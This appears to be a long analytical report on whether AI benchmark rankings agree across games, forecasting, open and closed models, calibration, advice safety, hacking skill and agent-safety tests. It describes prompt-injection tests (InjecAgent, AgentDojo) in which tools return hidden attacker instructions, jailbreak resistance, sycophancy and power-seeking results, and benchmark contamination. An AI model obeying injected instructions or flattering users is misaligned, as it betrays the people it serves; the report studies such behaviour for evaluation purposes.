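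They don't show that the index can rank two current leaders on such puzzles. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* has the same format, with 100 new positions from a game that everyone knows. According to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was first of 55 models on it in July with 64%. With 100 puzzles, the standard error of that score is about five points, so a model a few points behind could easily be as good. On the same list, GPT-5.6 Sol was 59th of 158 on a test of how often models detect nonsense.

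### An obscure board game

In Earthborne Rangers, a player explores a wilderness, completes missions and manages a deck of cards that shrinks with fatigue. Epoch AI chose the game because models are unlikely to have memorised it, it needs little spatial reasoning, and good play takes planning over several hours. In the test, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent gets a short version of the rules, a card lookup tool, a map and a folder for notes. It plays the opening segment ten times, and the first eight attempts are for learning. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of the last two attempts. It has to discover the objectives for itself. Epoch AI now repeats this procedure five times per model.

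At the July 2026 launch, models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 attempts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. A guide with an experienced player's advice added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions".

The order of models agreed only loosely with the general index. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, as expected from the index. But Epoch AI thought GPT-5.2 was plausibly about as good as GPT-5.5 at the game, even though its index puts GPT-5.5 ahead by 4.5 points. Those first results came from only one to three runs per model, so the order was uncertain.

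The harness mattered at least as much as the model. Epoch AI compared a low and a high limit on how long an agent's history can grow before compaction. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better with the low limit, and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse, so this setting moves the gap between them by about 25 points, or five objectives. At the time, Epoch AI reported each model's better result. It now runs every model at the low limit except the Fable series, the only models it found to benefit significantly from a higher one.

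Generality Labs, a firm that Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, praised the game as a test but thought the note-taking set-up limited models' learning. Epoch AI accepted much of the criticism but made few of the suggested changes, because it wants to measure how models manage their own notes.

Then GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, Epoch AI reported in October. It had worked out how to exploit a card that lets a player bypass much of the fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without realising its potential, and so had the best of Epoch AI's 13 human testers. Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September 2026 because it wanted to measure learning in general rather than whether a model can find "one weird trick". Several other leading models scored about the same without the card. Astra's published score comes from a run without it. Epoch AI says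 leading models now beat the median human on average and occasionally match the best human.

The two versions of the game measure different things, and a user could reasonably care about either. A company that wants an agent to find loopholes in a new system would learn more from the original game. Rankings on a single unusual task can also change abruptly, as when one discovery took Astra from its rivals' level to a perfect score.

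Models have also begun to learn from practice. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models completed two or three more. In July, the gains had been around zero or negative. It isn't clear whether the models became better at learning in general or whether their developers trained them on similar games.

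### Forecasts about simulated worlds

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) includes enough scores for a proper comparison with the index. The researchers asked 24 models to predict events in three simulated worlds: a city in an open version of SimCity, a war between five computer-controlled civilizations in the game FreeCiv, and an epidemic among 5,000 simulated people. Each model reads a report on the world at one moment and answers questions about its future. The researchers then rerun the simulation 1,000 times from that moment to find out how often each event happens.

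A forecast's score is how much more error it has than a forecast of the true probability, so lower is better. For events of moderate probability, the score is (f − q)², where f is the forecast and q is the share of replays in which the event happens. For example, a forecast of 20% for an event that happens half the time scores 0.09. For rare events, where q is 5% or less, the score uses a logarithmic penalty instead.

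The table gives Spearman's ρ between models' accuracy and their position on Epoch AI's index for 24 models (23 in the vaccination row).

| World | Questions | ρ with the index |
|---|---|---|
| City | Events of middling probability | 0.80 |
| City | Rare events | 0.75 |
| City | Quantities such as population | 0.82 |
| Strategy game | Events of middling probability | 0.18 |
| Strategy game | Rare events | 0.34 |
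| Strategy game | Quantities such as territory | 0.59 |
| Strategy game | Events, after learning one new fact | 0.38 |
| Epidemic | New infections | 0.75 |
| Epidemic | New infections after vaccination | 0.67 |
| All nine sets combined | | 0.86 |

The combined ranking agrees with the index better than any single set of questions does, but one unusual task is comparable to a single set, and for single sets ρ ranges from 0.18 to 0.82.

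In the strategy game, a model's rank could depend on a habit of giving low probabilities to everything rather than on skill. Models with this habit did well on rare events and badly on moderately common ones, and the rankings on the two kinds of event had a correlation of −0.70. The table shows the ranks of six of the 24 models.

| Model | Index | All forecasts combined | Strategy game, middling events | Strategy game, rare events |
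|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | 1 | 5 | 20 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 1 | 6 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7 | 9 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 18 | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 18 | 23 | 23 | 2 |

No model predicted the middling events better than a baseline that used how often similar events happened in the other games, so placing second or third on them is not much of an achievement. Lee and colleagues also measured how well each model's forecasts separated likely events from unlikely ones, regardless of whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall. On the same questions, this ability correlated with the index at ρ = 0.72. The forecasts did reflect general ability, but the models' overall tendency to guess high or low hid much of it in the scores.

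As in other studies, the combined correlation is high largely because the models range so widely in ability, from Llama 4 Scout to Claude Fable. Among the eight models with the highest index values, ρ is only 0.48, calculated from the ranks in the published tables. Claude Fable led the index but came fifth on the combined forecasts. On Lee and colleagues' scale, its errors were typically about a fifth larger than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best forecaster.

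Small changes in the prompt greatly changed the ranks of individual models. Lee and colleagues tried 11 versions of the prompt for quantities in the city, with different amounts of history, instructions and question formats. The correlation with the index was between 0.64 and 0.86 in every version, but one model moved 13 places out of 24 between two versions. The lowest correlation between two versions' rankings was 0.61. Some versions asked about different periods in the city's history, which accounts for part of the movement. In two comparisons that kept the periods the same, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.87, so wording and format alone probably reversed the order of about one in six pairs of models.

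In the strategy game, models moved by up to 14 places on rare events when Lee and colleagues asked many questions per prompt instead of one. The two runs were 11 days apart and some models had changed provider, so the prompt may not be the only cause. Individual models' ranks can therefore change even when the correlation with an index stays steady.

The worlds were new, but they ran on existing simulators, which Lee and colleagues say are probably in the models' training data. They tested this for the city simulator with 206 statements about how the program works. Among models with similar index values, those that knew the program better also forecast its middling events better (partial correlation 0.59), but the relationship was much weaker for rare events (0.12). Some models confused the program with later SimCity games. GPT-5 Mini, for instance, accepted 60% of the statements about features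 that exist only in those games. Claude Fable came first on the test but also drafted the statements, so its result warrants some caution.

The ranking does seem to reflect forecasting ability outside simulations. It correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval leaderboard and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which both use real events. But its correlation with a third leaderboard, ForecastBench, was 0.37 across 17 models, with an interval that includes zero.

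### Open and closed models on public and private tests

In May 2026 the researchers who run WeirdML compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service or a partner's. They used nine public benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU and Terminal-Bench, and eight private ones, including WeirdML, FrontierMath, METR's Time Horizons and the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Test makers keep the questions in private benchmarks from the public and, as far as possible, from developers.

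The researchers measured the gap between closed and open models in months. For most benchmarks, they set a threshold every five percentage points. Each gap is the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model passing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024 and passed several thresholds that DeepSeek R1 passed on 20 January 2025, a gap of about 4.3 months. The researchers date each gap by the open model's release, so the figures show how long ago closed models first performed as well as today's best open ones. They don't count thresholds that no open model has passed yet.

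Across about 110 data points, the gap was roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. On both, it was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since.

Epoch AI found that the lag on its capability index has averaged four months since January 2026, close to the figure for public tests. The average gap was eight index points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two methods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but an index that relies largely on public tests would probably understate the lag on hidden ones.

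The researchers describe several weaknesses in their data:

- To keep private questions secret, testers often run open Chinese models through outside providers that promise not to store data. Such providers sometimes serve a model badly, which would lower its score on private tests in particular and exaggerate the gap. The researchers themselves, METR and Epoch AI all use such providers, so their private tests are open to this problem. The researchers weren't sure about the other testers.
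- Some private tests are partly exposed. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and ARC Prize has sent its questions through companies' own services. Both would help closed models and could also exaggerate the gap.
- Many of the older scores on public tests come from developers' own reports, with different settings.
- Few benchmarks had tested every important model, so someone had to judge whether a missing model would have passed a threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them to include more data.

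The private tests also cover different subjects from the public ones. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category, which had the largest gap, are private. The researchers think secrecy is the more important cause, but 17 benchmarks are too few to separate its effect from that of the kind of task. The difference between four to six months and eight to ten is probably too large to be due entirely to these problems, though its exact size is uncertain.

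### How practice on known tests reverses the order

When open models trail closed ones by more months on private tests than on public tests, some pairs of models switch order between the two. Suppose open models trail by five months on public tests and nine on private ones. An open model released in December then matches the best closed model of July on public tests, but only the best closed model of March on private ones. A closed model that led the field in May will therefore rank below the open model on public tests and above it on private ones.

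One cause is contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Zheng, Lin and colleagues quote an example from OpenAI about SWE-bench, the collection of software bugs. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a bug's description and the correct fix when given only the task's identifier.

The other cause is training on the test task, which Zhang and colleagues equalised by fine-tuning every model. It is harder to detect than contamination and may not be deliberate. According to the May comparison, developers prefer training tasks with answers a computer can check, which are also the easiest tasks to turn into benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models, who have fewer resources, may concentrate on central fields such as coding and neglect many less central but valuable ones.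 Their models would then be closer to the leaders on a leaderboard than on unusual work.

Neither practice changes a ranking if it helps every model equally. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* makes this point about distortions that don't depend on the model. Two models swap places only if the weaker one gains more, by a margin larger than the gap in ability. For example, if an open model would score 60 without special preparation and a closed one 66, and preparation adds 12 points to the open model and 3 to the closed one, the open model leads 72 to 69 on the public test. On a new private test of equal difficulty, the closed model would lead 66 to 60.

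Averaging more public benchmarks doesn't remove the effect of unequal preparation, which favours the same group of models each time, whereas chance reverses pairs in both directions and tends to average out over many tests. Rank correlation can also stay high despite this bias. Ten open and ten closed models form 190 pairs, 100 of which compare an open model with a closed one. If 20 of those 100 pairs reverse, each with the open model ahead on public tests and behind on private ones, and all other pairs keep their order, Kendall's τ is still 0.79.

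A benchmark score can thus be good evidence about one developer's models and weak evidence about another's. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same benchmark supports different conclusions for systems with different "optimisation histories". Unequal preparation is probably less of a problem when a buyer compares two closed models, or two open ones, than when they compare a closed model with an open one. The May researchers suspect that the gap is even larger on real work, because developers also prepare for the kinds of task in private tests, but they call this speculation.

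### New wording and new kinds of task

Rewording questions is an easy way to check whether models have memorised the answers. In *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, a workshop paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Paul reports that rankings within a group of models barely changed over 264,761 paraphrased questions. τ was above 0.9, so fewer than one pair of models in 20 changed order. Memorised wording therefore didn't decide the order of those models. The test can't detect whether models were trained on a type of question, because a paraphrased question is still the same type.

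Models with the same score can also differ in how much rewording affects them. Paul found two models that both scored 100% on the original questions but differed about 40-fold in how much paraphrasing affected them. Tests on which all the top models do well also rank those models poorly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that the top models on the mathematics test Math-500 were only one point apart, while the standard error of the difference between two models was 3.4 points.

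Paul's results for successor tests, which replace a benchmark with a harder, differently structured one, are less uniform. From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, scores fell from 93.9% to 77.8%, but the models kept their order. Some of that drop may come from faulty questions, since OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The ranking still carried over, but the new tasks were bugs of a similar kind and so only mildly novel.

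Scores fell from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, which replaced static puzzles with games. Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *Research & Development World*). With scores this close to zero, the launch ranking couldn't show which model was best at learning an unfamiliar game, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra's far higher scores had made it out of date. ARC Prize found that once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

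## Safety tests that follow general ability and safety tests that do not

A buyer may care less about a model's general ability than about whether it tells the truth, flatters its users or helps them do harm. Researchers publish benchmarks for these properties too, and a buyer could skip a lot of testing if a model's general rank already predicted its rank on them. In 2024, Ren and colleagues measured how closely dozens of safety benchmarks follow general ability. They worried that when a safety score rises with every larger model, a developer can present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety, a practice they call "safetywashing".

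### Correlating safety scores with general ability

Their method for language models has four steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as MMLU, two sets of mathematics problems and the common-sense tests HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They standardized each benchmark's scores.
2. They computed the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance. A model's value on it is its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
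3. They turned every safety score so that higher means safer. For a jailbreak test, which tries to get a model past its refusals, the score became the share of attempts that fail. For a test of hazardous knowledge, a model that answers more questions correctly gets a lower score.
4. They calculated Spearman's ρ between the capability scores and each set of safety scores.

The table gives some of the results for chat models, which Ren and colleagues print as percentages (82.2% for the first row). The last column uses the arccos formula to estimate from ρ how often the more capable of two models is also the safer one. A value of 50% would mean that general rank does not help predict which model is safer.

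| Test | What a high score means | ρ with capability | More capable model is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 81% of pairs |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 80% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions about people | 0.33 | 61% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get past its refusals | −0.31 | 40% |
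| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | 33% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | 27% |
| WMDP, chemical | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.81 | 20% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.86 | 17% |
| WMDP, biological | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 | 16% |

Results were similar when the computing power used to train each model replaced the capability score. That figure was known or could be estimated for 21 of the 26 models. Computing power had a correlation of 0.82 with ETHICS scores and 0.83 with TruthfulQA scores. A developer could therefore have improved both scores just by training a bigger model.

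As a reference point for a high correlation, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 0.815. Their general benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.675 on average, but that is a low bar, because a benchmark usually correlates better with a composite of many tests than with any single one. If the first component explains 70.8% of the variance, the typical general benchmark correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. ETHICS and TruthfulQA come very close to that, so on this panel they behaved almost like two more general benchmarks.

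This panel is from 2024, and all its models are now old. They also span a very wide range of ability, which moves correlations away from zero in both directions. Among a handful of current leaders, a general ranking would probably predict ethics knowledge less well than the table suggests, and the tendency of more capable models to score worse on the hazardous-knowledge tests would probably be weaker too. For 26 models, the ρ between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the −0.31 for human-written jailbreaks is compatible with no relationship, but the −0.67 for sycophancy is not.

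ρ also ignores the size of the differences. On MACHIAVELLI it is clearly negative, but the models' scores differ little, so a buyer who picked the most capable model would have given up little on that test.

### Two measures of calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of calibration on the same models and questions, and found that one follows general accuracy almost perfectly and the other hardly at all.

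The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence c, and suppose that a share a of them are right. The squared error is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one, so the average is

a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term on the right is the calibration error, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Ren and colleagues call the second the refinement term. It doesn't contain c, so a model can't improve it by adjusting its confidence. Averaging both terms over all confidence levels gives the Brier score. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error averages only the first term, then takes the square root. Three invented models show how much the two measures can differ. Lower is better in every column after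 the third.

| Model | Answers right | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| C | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Model C is the only miscalibrated model, yet it has the best (lowest) Brier score. Overconfidence of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the score, because the error is squared, while a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% adds 0.12. Differences in accuracy between models therefore affect the score much more than differences in calibration.

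The data fit this explanation. On MMLU, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for the Brier score and 0.201 for the RMS calibration error. For 44 image classifiers on ImageNet, the figures were 0.985 and 0.152. (Ren and colleagues' Brier score averages over all the answer options rather than the chosen one alone, so the split above describes it only approximately.)

The Brier score is still a sensible way to compare two methods of calibrating the same model, since the accuracy then hardly changes. Across different models, it gives nearly the same ranking as accuracy. A clinic that wants a model to flag its own uncertain answers would learn almost nothing from it beyond how accurate the models are, and the general leaderboard wouldn't help it predict their RMS calibration error either.

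### Knowledge and conduct

Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish tests of what a model knows from tests of how it tends to behave. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral consideration. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test record what a model does when a bad choice is available, and more capable models did worse on both.

The hazardous-knowledge tests belong with the knowledge tests, although they are at the bottom of the table. WMDP consists of questions with right answers, and before step 3 reversed the scores, accuracy on them correlated with capability at 0.81 to 0.88, about as strongly as accuracy on ETHICS did. Models that do better on exams know more about both ethics and dangerous subjects, and only the scoring rule makes the first count as safe and the second as unsafe.

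One dataset, BBQ, contains both kinds of test. Its questions invite stereotyped answers. In the ambiguous half, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the correct response is that it can't be determined. Scores on this half correlated with general ability at ρ = −0.37. In the other half, the text contains the answer, so the questions test reading comprehension, and ρ was 0.77. BBQ includes the second half only as a comparison, but Ren and colleagues point out that developers, including Google DeepMind, have cited it as a measure of safety.

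Ren and colleagues warn against relying on the distinction without measuring, and a test's name can be a poor guide to whether it follows general ability. TruthfulQA sounds like a test of honesty but follows general ability as closely as an exam does. AdvGLUE sounds like a test of robustness because it alters the wording of ordinary language tasks, but its ρ was 0.66, about the same as that of the unaltered tasks (0.62). Three types of jailbreak, which also aim to make a model go wrong, had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43.

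### What a low correlation leaves open

Many safety benchmarks mostly repeat the general ranking, so Ren and colleagues recommend that designers publish each benchmark's correlation with capability and aim for a low one. They accept that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation of about zero with capability and would measure nothing about safety.

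An unreliable safety test can look independent of capability whatever it measures. By the attenuation formula, a test with a reliability of 0.1 could not show a correlation above about 0.32 with even a perfectly measured capability score. Most of the gender-bias tools that Guey and colleagues tried on leading models were very noisy, so a low correlation with capability would not show that they measure something separate. A designer who wants to claim independence would have to show that the test gives models similar scores when rerun.

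The correlation can also be low or negative because weak models are too incompetent to be harmful. A small model may fail a jailbreak test's harmful task because it can't write a useful answer, and this may explain some of the apparent safety of small models in the table. Such a failure would not show how the same model would behave if it were more able.

A high correlation with general ability isn't a flaw for buyers. If the test measures something they want, the general leaderboard already ranks models on it fairly well, and they can save separate testing for the properties where it doesn't. Similarly, Ren and colleagues think researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve on their own.

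### Advice for people with few options

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) has a newer panel of models and is based on a more practical idea of harm. It contains 400 requests for advice from people whose options are limited by law, poverty, illness or other people's power over them. The person asking never states the limit directly. In one request, a doctoral student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban, and a model that misses this may tell her to apply for an emergency visa. The situations come from reports by United Nations agencies and human rights organizations. People from the regions concerned checked a random half of the requests and recognised the intended situation in 94.5% of them.

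An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several questions, including whether the model understood the situation and whether the person could actually follow the advice. Iranmanesh and colleagues call the second score "Capability", but the table below calls it "feasibility" because it doesn't measure general ability. Two more scores cover physical harm, meaning that following the advice could lead to injury, arrest or death, and social harm, meaning that it could bring punishment from the person's family, employer or community. Higher scores are safer. The overall score excludes both harm scores.

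| Model | Overall | Feasibility | Physical harm | Social harm | Harm average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.39 | 4.17 | 3.48 | 2.68 | 3.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.99 | 3.63 | 2.99 | 2.73 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.95 | 3.63 | 3.08 | 2.74 | 2.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.60 | 3.11 | 3.05 | 3.07 | 3.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.44 | 2.92 | 3.12 | 2.78 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.26 | 2.75 | 2.73 | 2.45 | 2.59 |
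| LFM2-24B | 1.84 | 1.51 | 2.19 | 1.62 | 1.91 |

GPT-6.1 Sol is clearly the best of the 15 models overall, but it ranks seventh on social harm, and its harm average is only 0.02 above that of Kimi K2.6, whose advice is much less feasible. Claude Opus 4.8 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.71 on feasibility but trails it by 0.09 on harm.

The ρ between the overall score and the harm average, calculated from the published scores, is 0.87 across all 15 models but 0.15 among the eight with the highest overall scores. Most of the agreement comes from the four weakest models, which give much less safe advice than the others. Below eighth place, the two rankings are nearly the same. With eight models, ρ has a standard deviation of about 0.38 by chance alone, so the drop is large enough to take seriously but not to measure precisely. Someone could rely on the overall ranking to choose between a leading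 model and a very small one, but not to choose among the leaders for a refugee helpline.

As one developer's models improve, their advice can become safer even when the ranking across developers doesn't track safety. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, the average harm score (higher is safer) rose by 0.49, more than the gap between the best and eighth-best models on harm. The physical harm score rose by 0.75 and the social harm score by 0.23.

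Iranmanesh and colleagues also report that models with higher overall scores have a wider gap between how caring they sound and how safe their advice is, with a correlation of 0.96. This is partly because tone counts toward the overall score and varies far more between models (2.13 to 4.76) than harm does (1.91 to 3.08), so the gap mostly reflects tone. Still, users can't tell from an answer's sympathetic tone whether its advice is safe.

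The four weakest models scored higher on avoiding harm than on feasibility. Iranmanesh and colleagues read some of these models' answers and found that they often contained less information, which leaves fewer chances to recommend something dangerous. The researchers don't consider this a kind of safety worth aiming for.

The judge that gave these scores is one of the 15 models, and its overall and harm scores may share its biases, which would make them agree more than they should. However, it agreed well with human annotators from the regions on a subset of answers (Cohen's κ of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a second judge from OpenAI gave similar scores on another subset. The overall score also comes from HearsayBench, not from a general leaderboard, so comparing it with the harm score compares two parts of the same test.

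### Hacking skill above and below the trend

The WMDP results suggest that knowledge useful to attackers grows with general ability. Researchers can see how closely a particular recent model follows that pattern by using hacking tests, in which the model must produce working results rather than answer questions.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. The best scores have risen roughly linearly since early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organizations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. On CyScenarioBench, one of the component benchmarks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and its successor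 Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was easy to miss at first because some testers had used an early version that was about level with GPT-5.5, and several older benchmarks were too nearly solved to separate the two models. Newer, harder tests showed the gap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, also judged Mythos Preview a step up on earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

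Epoch AI is less sure about the related skill of finding software flaws, because current models have nearly solved every benchmark that measures it. Twenty-one organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than their 2025 baseline, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code of curl, a heavily checked program. So even within cybersecurity, a model's rank on one skill may not predict its rank on another.

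The trend line tracks hacking ability by release date, not by general ability. A model seven months ahead of the line on hacking might also have been well ahead on everything else, and then its general rank would have predicted its hacking skill quite well. The seven-month lead shows that release date is a loose guide to hacking ability, but not how much of the jump was specific to hacking.

Kimi K3.1 Pro gives a more direct comparison, because its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, set out to lower its hacking score while raising the others. Moonshot noticed that the ability had grown with general coding training, although it hadn't trained the model to hack on purpose. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared versions on its own test, with the results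 that Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cut | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |

The cut moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, to below it on Moonshot's hacking test, but K3.1 Pro's general rank stayed very high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. It had 337 points, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model. A buyer who ranked open models by this general index would therefore have placed K3.1 Pro above V4.1-Flash, the reverse of their order on the hacking test.

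The evidence for that reversal is weak. All four percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7), so the test probably has only 21 tasks. If so, removing the material lowered the score by two tasks and DeepSeek leads by one, and either difference could be due to chance. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 between the two Kimi models is far too large to be chance, and it happened despite the removal. Removing the material affected the score much less than general training did. Moonshot also ran the test itself, and outsiders can't repeat it.

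Another of Moonshot's statements implies a more robust reversal in rank. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still worse at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months when it launched in October. No public closed model reached K3.1 Pro's score on the Progress Index until the start of September, so all of those older models rank below it in general ability. If Moonshot is right, at least some of them are weaker overall but better at hacking.

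Government tests also suggest that open models trail further on hacking than on general benchmarks. By Raschka's count, the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the closed leaders on the Progress Index when its weights came out. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3's hacking ability together in July (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Shen reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models (*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). AISI also estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones on hacking by four to seven months.

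K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out in November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, and that neither completed the institute's hardest one. Mythos 5 dates from June, so K3.1 Pro was about five months behind on hacking, more than twice its lag on the general index. The cut may have contributed to the difference, but K3 had shown a similar gap, and the two lags come from different tests. AISI describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach this level, so the five-month lag gave little protection to anyone relying on the cut to keep the model's hacking ability low.

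## Whether one safety ranking can stand in for another

Many buyers would like a single safety score alongside a model's general rank. Any reputable safety benchmark would do if they all ranked models in much the same order. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this for agents by running four agent-safety benchmarks, with the official code, on up to 22 models released in 2024 or 2025 by nine developers. They also gave the models 500 questions from MMLU and all of GPQA Diamond, and averaged the two standardized results into a knowledge score.

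- In R-Judge, the model reads 571 records of an agent's past work and decides whether each one is unsafe.
- In InjecAgent, a tool returns data that contains an attacker's hidden instructions, and the test records whether the model follows them.
- In AgentHarm, a user asks the model to carry out harmful jobs with several steps, and the score depends on how much of each job it completes.
- AgentDojo also plants hidden instructions, but inside a simulated workplace where the agent has ordinary work to do.

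Only five models have AgentDojo results, which is too few for a comparison. Eighteen models have scores on the other three benchmarks, and the table shows five of those eighteen. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer. The R-Judge column gives the share of harmless records that the model classified as harmless.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
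| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 (15th) | 0.77 (11th) | 0.81 (2nd) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.80 (5th) | 0.34 (16th) | 0.35 (15th) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 (joint 11th) | 0.89 (4th) | 0.31 (16th) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |

o3-mini does well on all three, but the other four models are near the top of one list and near the bottom of another. Llama 3.1 8B is the most extreme case. Some of its lead on AgentHarm may come from limited ability, because a harmful task that the model attempts and fails counts as safe. Its InjecAgent score is also doubtful because it is based on only the 116 of its 300 answers that were in a usable form. If every model's unusable answers counted as resisted attacks, Llama 3.1 8B would score 0.74 and rank 13th.

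Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's questions into random halves, and the two halves gave almost identical model rankings, so the particular questions chosen don't explain the disagreement. They ran each model only once, though, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary between runs.

### A trade-off that vanished with more models

Spearman's ρ was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent (21 models), 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm (18 models) and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm (19 models). By the arccos formula, InjecAgent and AgentHarm rank about 60% of model pairs in opposite order, so using one ranking to choose between two models on the other would be slightly worse than guessing.

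Even that is a risky conclusion from so few models, as Wang and colleagues found with another pair of benchmarks. With seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless work and staying out of harmful work. With 18 models, it was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, which is about as often as two unrelated rankings of seven models would.

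The +0.02 correlation is also imprecise. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39. R-Judge's correlation with MMLU was similarly unstable and fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20.

### Why always answering "unsafe" scores well

R-Judge's official score isn't the share of harmless records recognised, but a measure called F1, which combines two other shares. Precision, P, is the share of a model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Recall, R, is the share of the unsafe records that it catches. Then

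F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

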